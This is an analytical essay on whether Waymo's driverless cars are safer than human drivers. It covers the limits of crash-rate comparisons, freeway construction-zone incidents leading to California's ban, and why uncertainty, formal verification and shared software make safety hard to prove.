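The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low a standard. Britain deliberately set a higher one, that of a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average mix of drivers, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does.

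Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. On that basis, halving the human injury rate would be a reasonable, if rough, correction for drunk, distracted and tired drivers, and Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, also found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent models with human drivers, so newer cars don't explain the difference either.

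Empty cars are a more serious complication. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, whereas about half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of comparable human crashes and 28 per cent of driverless ones, but in 44 per cent of driverless crashes when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is a strong reply because it shows that the cars have fewer violent collisions as well as fewer people to injure.

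Critics can also object that the companies write the crash reports themselves. Federal law requires the reports, and Waymo lets anyone download the list of crashes behind its figures, but the Cruise case showed that an operator can leave out the worst part of a crash. The wording of a report can also affect how a crash is classified. Jang used a language model to classify the reports and compared the results with coded data on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes the data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way based on the company's description.

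Waymo's comparison with human drivers has other gaps that are harder to fill. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages, and its main cities get almost no snow. It also combines many versions of its software because each one alone would have too few crashes to compare. The most important omission is freeways, where Waymo still had too few miles for a separate comparison.

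No other American operator publishes enough mileage for the same calculation, according to Teoh and colleagues, who warn against applying Waymo's results to other companies. The law requires operators to report crashes but not miles. Jang instead compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit someone else. But 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's, and the mix of crash types doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. Without mileage figures, nobody outside Tesla or Zoox can yet say whether their driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

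### What crash rates miss

A driverless car can break an important safety rule without crashing. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a Waymo drove round a bus that was doing both. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called this an "edge case", an unusual situation at the limits of what designers plan for.

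School buses are common, however. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several similar incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such a recall normally means a software update, which the company can send to the cars remotely.

In May 2026 the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Water hides the road surface, so even a car that measures the shape of a street very accurately may be unable to distinguish a puddle from a deep flood.

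Driverless cars also cause trouble at emergency scenes. In June 2026 CNN counted hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* lists some of them, including cars that drove into active crime scenes, ignored emergency road closures, ran red lights or came within inches of pedestrians. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin that March, and notes that federal crash data rarely include such delays. For the same reason, crash rates mostly omit the fleet's behaviour in the San Francisco power cut.

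Waymo told CNN that these were largely isolated incidents. It gives more than half a million rides a week, so even several hundred incidents would be a small fraction of its trips. Nobody counts how often people drive through police cordons, so there is no human rate for comparison. But people who repeatedly pass stopped school buses can lose their licences even if they never hit a child, and it is reasonable to judge a fleet by the same standard.

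### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, said that freeway driving was easy to learn but "very hard to master". Baron also reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's engineering directors, warned that collisions are more severe on freeways. Kreitmann added that construction and police activity can look different there, and both became problems within a year.

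In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car had sped up as it entered roadworks with police in the distance. Officers chased it until it left the highway and stopped in a residential area. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

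On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the city, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

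On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, both for testing and for carrying passengers. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying the cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel.

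Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV was right to act before any occurred. A car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as at 25, and road workers have little protection. Waymo's published crash rates leave out freeways, so they can't show whether the department's concern is justified. By the RAND calculation, measuring the risk would require waiting for enough deaths, which would defeat the purpose of having a regulator.

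The order has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 19 November, the cars were still carrying passengers on city streets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Waymo said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway service. The company has a commercial reason to hurry. Philip Koopman says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that airport trips are a huge part of its potential business and are awkward without freeways.

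### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Pinto distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that help to explain how a car that avoids 96 per cent of injury crashes at junctions can still drive into a closed lane. Aleatoric uncertainty is random variation in the thing being observed, such as noise in a sensor's readings. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more information could in principle reduce.

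Engineers can handle random variation well because they can describe it with probabilities. If the random errors in a laser sensor's distance readings are independent, averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error to a tenth. Engineers can also use known failure rates to calculate how much backup equipment a system needs. Pinto notes that the aviation industry has used such methods to reduce the chance of losing control of a commercial aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour.

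Averaging more measurements doesn't help if the car misinterprets them. Suppose the software locates every cone to within a centimetre but takes a row that closes a lane to be the edge of an open one. A hundred more pictures will give the same wrong answer, probably with greater confidence. At the traffic break, the car may have located the patrol cars exactly without recognizing that traffic was supposed to stay behind them. WFTV reports that Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told a local television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still often miss the context.

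Pinto points out that physical laws stay fixed, while the people and machines around an autonomous system learn and adapt to it. For example, once drivers discover that a robotaxi always yields, some will cut in front of it more often, and a model trained on how they drove before will predict their behaviour less accurately.

Waymo's engineers knew about the hazards behind some of these failures, so The Star's description of cars meeting situations for which they have no script is too generous as an explanation for all of them. Nobody can list every strange event in advance, but the rule about school buses is in every driver's handbook, and Kreitmann mentioned freeway construction before the service opened. The engineers apparently knew too little about how varied real closures look, or about how their software would interpret them. More testing could have reduced this ignorance, though it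 would have taken some time and money.

### Where formal proof runs out

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tested. For a car it has the form

if A holds, then G is guaranteed,

where A describes the car and its surroundings and G is the safe behaviour. A controller suits this form well. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and physics limits how fast they can change. Engineers can therefore write down A and prove, for instance, that a car obeying the following-distance rule will not hit the vehicle ahead.

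For perception, the proof would have to show that the software reports a closure whenever a camera image contains one. Nobody can define exactly which images those are, because a closure may consist of cones, barrels, a parked lorry with a flashing arrow or a worker holding a sign, in any light and partly hidden by traffic. Without that definition, engineers have no standard to prove the software against. Size is also an obstacle, as it is for checking any large network, because one camera image has millions of pixels.

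Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a further difficulty with an instruction to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. The car has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each step in its own terms, but perception deals with sensor signals, while the decision deals with objects and rules. A proof about the whole car has to connect them, and it fails if perception produces the wrong list of objects.

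Driverless cars can also fail when the rules of the road change, even if they perceive everything correctly. A proof that a car obeys lane markings and signals doesn't cover a traffic break, in which a police officer's driving temporarily overrides both. The car on Interstate 280 would have been wrong to pass even if it had kept a provably safe distance from every vehicle. People handle such cases by doing what seems reasonable, but Leahy and colleagues say that reasonable behavior is very hard to turn into requirements.

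Software can monitor the car while it drives. A monitor can detect that the brakes have become weaker, but it can't by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. Monitors also need to detect when the car's picture of its surroundings is no longer accurate, and researchers are still looking for reliable ways to do this.

Designers can avoid some of the problem by making the surroundings simpler. Pinto's example is warehouse robots that navigate by markers placed for them. Highway departments could do something similar by having every closure broadcast its position in a standard format, though a crew that forgot to switch on its transmitter would create a new hazard. The other option is to keep the cars away from what they can't yet handle, as California did with its order.

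### The same mistake in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Suppose a badly marked closure misleads one driver in 1,000. If 20 people approach it separately, the chance that three or more drive in is about one in a million. But a layout that misleads one driverless car may well mislead others running the same software. On 5 November, three Waymos entered the same closure.

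The statistics are also less reliable because the cars share software. The Poisson intervals assume that crashes happen independently, but a faulty update could raise the risk in thousands of cars overnight. A good record over 271 million miles is evidence mainly about the software versions in use during those miles.

Waymo can correct a mistake in thousands of cars at once by updating their software, whereas a person who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving. Such updates have sometimes been enough for regulators. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating 22 reports of Waymo cars that had crashed or behaved unexpectedly, and it ended the investigation after the company updated its software.

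The freeway fixes were less successful. Waymo corrected its software after the incidents in May, but its cars drove into another closure in November. The fix may have covered only the layouts engineers had already seen.

The 3/N rule gives an estimate of how much testing a better fix needs. If the old software entered one in every 1,000 closures it met, the new version would have to handle about 3,000 in a row without entering one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. To show a tenfold improvement, it would have to handle 30,000. A large fleet could encounter that many closures, whereas measuring small differences in deaths would take billions of miles. The calculation assumes that the closures in the test are as varied as the ones the cars will meet later.
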